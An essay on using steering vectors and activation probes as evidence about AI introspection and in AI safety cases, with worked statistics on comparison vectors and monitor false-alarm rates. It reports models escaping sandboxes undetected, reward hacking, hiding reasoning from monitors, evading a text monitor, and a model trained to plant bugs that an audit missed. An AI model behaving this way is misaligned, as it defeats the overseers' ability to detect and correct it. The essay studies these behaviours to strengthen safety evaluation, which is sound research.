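Concept injection uses steering to test whether a model can report on its own internal states. Researchers compute a vector for a concept such as "bread", add it to the model's activations while it is running, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. If the model answers "yes, bread", that is some evidence that it noticed something in its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as injecting "activation patterns associated with specific concepts" and observing how this changes what a model says about its mental states.

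Most steering experiments need a vector only to change behavior. Here the researchers also use the vector to score the model's report, by comparing the report with the thought they believe they planted. If the "bread" vector doesn't put the model in a state of thinking about bread, they are comparing the report with the wrong thought. The model might accurately report a thought about baking or breakfast and get no credit. It might also get credit for answering "bread" without having noticed anything, because the vector made that word more likely.

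The experiment thus assumes that the effect is specific to the vector and that the model uses the same direction to represent bread when nothing is injected. Both assumptions need separate evidence. To reduce the effect of the vector directly raising the probability of the word "bread", researchers could ask the model to answer with an arbitrary code, such as "7" for bread, and list the codes in the prompt. They could also compare the injected activation with the model's activations when it processes or generates text about bread.

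Some large open models also detect an injection but name the wrong concept, most often "apple". Detection alone is a weaker test of the vector, since any sufficiently unusual vector might produce a "yes". The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by also asking steered models unrelated factual questions. If injection raises the probability of "yes" on those too, the answer about injected thoughts is not specific to introspection. Its author concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

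*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish interventions on their internal state from changes to their input. The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general rather than internal tampering in particular. In a related test, models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the models' success didn't require access to their internal states.

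Some evidence points the other way. In one open model with 32 billion parameters, injection changed answers to control questions less than it changed answers to questions about introspection. When the researchers injected one of nine concepts, the model's responses carried up to 1.35 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it. The vector evidently made something about the concept available to the model, but this doesn't establish that the model was observing a thought. It could have inferred the concept from a new tendency to produce a particular word, as a person who suddenly keeps wanting to say "bread" could guess what the experimenter had in mind.

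In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of such experiments, which Jack Lindsey began in late 2025, and repeats existing setups on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He doesn't consider the question settled, because outsiders can't run these tests on the most capable models. But since open models show similar effects without clear introspection, he argues that researchers with access to the strongest models must show that theirs are different.

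## How a safety argument can use steering results

A steering experiment may end with a result such as "misbehavior rose from 0% to 8%". Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and needs an argument to support that decision. In fields such as nuclear power and rail, engineers write this argument down as a safety case, which consists of a claim about a particular system in a particular use, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them.

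Suppose a developer claims that a model won't sabotage research inside the company. As evidence, the developer reports that the model sabotaged nothing in 1,000 staged scenarios, even after testers subtracted a vector for "this is a test". The developer reasons that a model that behaved well only because it recognized the tests would have misbehaved after the subtraction. The claim could be wrong even if all the numbers are right, because subtracting the vector may not have stopped the model from recognizing the tests.

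METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades these parts separately. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR rated the information behind this claim as sufficient, found significant issues with the reasoning, and was uncertain whether to agree. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

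METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much misbehavior, or what kind, would contradict its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, a developer can explain away almost any steering result.

### White-box evidence in a risk report

White-box evidence comes from a model's internal computations rather than its text and actions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses steering as white-box evidence on one point. The report assesses whether the model would attempt serious harm and whether an attempt would succeed. Its answer to the first question depends partly on tests, so Anthropic has to consider that the model may have recognized them as tests.

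Anthropic's main reply is that it also monitored real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. But ordinary work seldom includes extreme or adversarial situations, so Anthropic relies on steering for those. When it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic calls this "some evidence" against misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal such misalignment, and that it did not use steering in its most realistic tests.

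Anthropic is less careful in the report's overall assessment, where it writes that steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". This is defensible because the report's threat model excludes intentional misuse by people, but anyone who read only the assessment would not learn that some misbehavior increased.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low in April. Its next report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that section for METR using only the report itself (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewers who have only the report can't rerun a steering experiment, so the report has to include what they need to judge the experiment, such as the results for comparison vectors.

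### Four uses with different burdens of proof

How much a steering result has to prove depends on the claim it supports. Developers can use steering in at least four ways:

| Use | Claim | Hidden assumption | Finding that would defeat it | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation in deployment | With this vector, the model misbehaves less | Real prompts resemble the tested ones, and the model doesn't change | The effect disappears or reverses on new prompts or after more training | Behavior and side effects on new prompts, measured again after every update |
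| Support for a monitor | This direction shows when the model is misbehaving | A direction that changes the behavior also detects it | The monitor misses too many cases or raises too many false alarms | Detection at the threshold used in deployment, on natural and disguised cases |
| Counterfactual in an evaluation | Without awareness of the test, the model would act like this | The vector changed that belief and little else | Unrelated vectors have the same effect, or the belief is still there | Comparison vectors and a separate measurement of the belief |
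| Evidence of absence | The model has no hidden disposition to do this | The attempt would have exposed the disposition | The same method misses a disposition that researchers planted | Several different methods, each tried on models with planted dispositions |

Using steering as a mitigation requires only the weakest conclusion in the previous section's list, that steering changes the behavior. The other three uses also require evidence about what the direction detects, what the vector changes, or what the experiment could have missed.

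### Vectors as safeguards

A company that adds an honesty vector to a deployed model claims only that the model then gives dishonest answers less often. Ordinary tests can check this, and the vector doesn't have to match the model's own representation of honesty, if it has one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons without labeled examples and steered open models with those neurons' output vectors. The vectors steered about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but this doesn't matter when the vectors are used only as a mitigation.

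It does matter whether the effect carries over to real prompts. A good average can hide reversals, so a test of an honesty vector should report how many conversations became *less* honest. Developers should also test on prompts they did not use to choose the vector, its layer or its strength. If the model never misbehaves on 300 randomly sampled prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Neither figure applies when users deliberately search for prompts that make the safeguard fail, so that case needs a separate test.

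Further training can also change what a vector does. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So a developer can't assume that a vector tested on one version of a model will work on the next.

A model may still have the ability or tendency to misbehave even when a mitigation works reliably. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. With steering, anyone who can switch the vector off gets the original model back. The safety case should therefore limit its claim to the model with the vector in place and state who could remove the vector.

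### Why developers want monitors that read activations

Most monitors of AI agents are language models that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

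Written reasoning is useful to a monitor partly because models need it to solve hard problems, but they now need it less. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only solve problems this way that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

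Monitoring only an agent's actions has also become less reliable. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, the model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes monitors as a core approach to stopping an agent before it causes harm.

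Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that read activations to detect misbehavior the model never puts into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

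### What an activation monitor has to prove

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors of this kind. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three of the most capable open models and three common benchmarks. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic coding examples and found that it was also active when the models cheated on real tasks. They report that probes for this signal caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

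To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One text described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output to cheat. This is good evidence that the direction responds to the topic of cheating, but a monitor has to detect the act. The test cases should include agents fixing flawed tests, because they may think about cheating without doing it.

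A steering result would not settle this either. Even if subtracting the direction made a model cheat less, the direction could still detect cheating poorly, since the best directions for steering and detection usually differ. A monitor can also work when the model makes no use of the direction, as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behavior. Causal evidence is more relevant to whether the monitor will keep working. If a signal merely accompanies cheating, further training can separate the two without making the model cheat any less.

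Even a high AUROC can give a false impression, because how useful an alarm is depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of reward hacking and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest runs:

| Invented example, one million runs | Half of runs are hacks | One run in 1,000 is a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 450,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 25,000 | 49,950 |
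| Share of alarms that are real | 95% | 1.8% |

The same monitor would be excellent for benchmark runs like Goodfire's but nearly useless for catching rare sabotage if people had to check each alarm. In April, Anthropic's researchers manually reviewed about 50 agent runs a week from one of their monitoring systems, after other filters had discarded most of the alarms. A safety case should therefore report the monitor's detection rate at a false-alarm rate that the reviewers can handle.

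The developer also has to keep the monitor out of training, because a model that is penalized whenever the monitor raises an alarm may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic states in its April report that it did not train Mythos Preview against activation monitors. Because of a technical error, however, the code that calculates rewards could read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

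### A worked example with 20 comparison vectors

A safety argument that uses steering as a counterfactual needs more than a behavioral effect. In a hypothetical example, a team tests a model in 100 scenarios and records no misbehavior. The team then subtracts a vector for "this is a test", chosen in advance, and the model misbehaves in 8 scenarios. The team repeats the experiment with 20 comparison vectors of the same length, built from unrelated contrasts between ordinary sentences and applied at the same layer and tokens. The model misbehaves in 1 to 7 scenarios, depending on the comparison vector.

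Every comparison vector caused some misbehavior, so the unsteered rate of 0% is the wrong baseline for judging what is special about the test vector. The team should ask how often a vector with nothing special about it would come first among the 21. If the test vector is just another member of the group, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the largest effect. The rank-based p-value is therefore

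p = (1 + number of comparison vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of comparison vectors) = (1 + 0) / (1 + 20) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

This is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and is the lowest value that 20 comparison vectors can give. Reaching 0.01 would take at least 99 vectors.

The calculation assumes the team chose the vector before seeing any results. Suppose it had tried 14 test vectors, as many as Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported only the best. Even if none of them was special, there would be a 14/34, or 41%, chance that one of the 14 had the largest effect among all 34 vectors.

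The test vector's margin over the strongest comparison vector was also only one scenario, and repeating the experiment with 100 new scenarios could easily reverse their order. If the true rates were 8% and 7%, the team would need about 5,500 scenarios per vector for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

| Sentence for the report | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the vector raised misbehavior from 0% to 8% in these 100 scenarios. | Yes. |
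| The effect was larger than that of any of 20 comparison vectors (1% to 7%, p = 0.048). | Yes, with a description of how the team chose all 21 vectors. |
| Awareness of being tested prevents misbehavior in 8% of scenarios. | No. Vectors unrelated to testing produced up to 7%. |
| There is a 95% chance that awareness affects the model's behavior. | No. The p-value assumes that the vector isn't special, so it can't give the probability that it is. |
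| The model would misbehave in 8% of such situations in deployment. | No. Steering may have changed other things, and the scenarios aren't a sample of real use. |

If the test vector had caused misbehavior in only 3 scenarios, well within the range of the comparison vectors, the team could report that it had found no specific effect. It could not conclude that awareness makes no difference, because the vector might not have changed the model's awareness.

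To claim more, the team needs to measure the belief separately. It could train a probe for "this is a test" on different texts and check that the vector lowers the probe's score at later layers while the comparison vectors don't. It should also confirm that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks.

Comparing scenarios can also help show whether the vector works by removing the model's awareness of being tested. If it does, it should cause most of its misbehavior in scenarios that the unsteered model recognizes as tests, and little in those it already takes to be real. A vector that simply disrupts the model should cause misbehavior in both. Sorting the scenarios this way requires no new steering runs, but it does require a good measure of which ones the unsteered model recognized as tests. The model's written remarks alone may not provide that.

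### When an attempt to find misbehavior fails

A developer may also steer a model toward misbehavior, find none, and present this as evidence that the model has no disposition to misbehave. The April report on Mythos Preview gives three possible explanations when an assessment finds no evidence of an unknown harmful tendency: the model has no such tendency, it has one and hid it, or the tests never triggered it. Anthropic has to show that the last two are unlikely before it can conclude the first.

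Anthropic argued that hiding was unlikely because Mythos Preview was not good enough at keeping secrets or at complex reasoning that it didn't write down. This was reasonable in April, and Anthropic supported it with several tests, but the argument applies only to models with those limits. GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute problems and Lindsey's remark about Claude Mythos 5.2 indicate that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers can't simply reuse the argument for them.

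Anthropic has also tested whether its audits miss tendencies that don't appear during the audit. It trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after the model had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this model, although audits had caught the misaligned models in earlier exercises. Steering to remove the model's awareness of being tested probably would not have helped, because the model would still have lacked a memory file from earlier sessions. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behavior once it occurred, which is a good reason not to rest a safety case on the audit alone.

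One failed attempt to trigger misbehavior is therefore weak evidence unless we know how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden disposition, and that a steering test would expose it half the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 5.3%. If three such tests find nothing, and their chances of missing the disposition are independent, it falls to 1.4%. But if all three would miss it for the same reason, such as a missing memory file, the second and third tests add no evidence, and the probability stays at 5.3%.

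Ten steering vectors tried on the same scenarios are closer to one test than to ten. Evidence would be stronger if it combined steering with new scenarios, monitored real use and an attempt to elicit the behavior through training. The developer should try each method on models with planted dispositions, ideally planted by people who don't run the audit, and publish the cases where the method fails. METR recommends setting aside some assessment techniques that nobody may use while improving the model, so that a good result is less likely to reflect fixes aimed at the test.

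### When imperfect evidence is better than none

These requirements may seem excessive when companies release models every few weeks and their written reasoning is becoming less informative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it argues for working directly on practical problems and judging progress by empirical results. This view naturally extends to the claim that a steering vector or probe with known flaws still provides information that nobody would otherwise have.

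A result that might be misleading is still useful as a lead if someone will check it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used these autoencoders to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, then corroborated the findings with independent methods. The researchers would have lost some time if the tool had misled them, but without it they might never have looked for these cases.

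A safety argument can also include an extra monitor without proof that its probe reads a clean linear feature. Outside testers of Anthropic's text-based monitor found one strategy that evaded it almost every time. Suppose a text monitor misses 30% of sabotage and an activation monitor misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, using both leaves only 12% undetected, even though the activation monitor is the worse of the two. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, it adds only false alarms. The developer can find out how much their mistakes overlap by testing both on the same examples.

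The pragmatic argument fails when people trust a weak result enough to drop a stronger safeguard. A developer might start from the earlier 10% chance of a hidden disposition and plan to release the model without extra monitoring if that chance falls below 2%. If the developer believes its steering test exposes 90% of such dispositions, a clean result lowers its estimate to 1.1%, and it releases the model without the monitoring. If the test really exposes only 20%, the chance is still 8.2%, and the developer has dropped monitoring it would have kept without the test.
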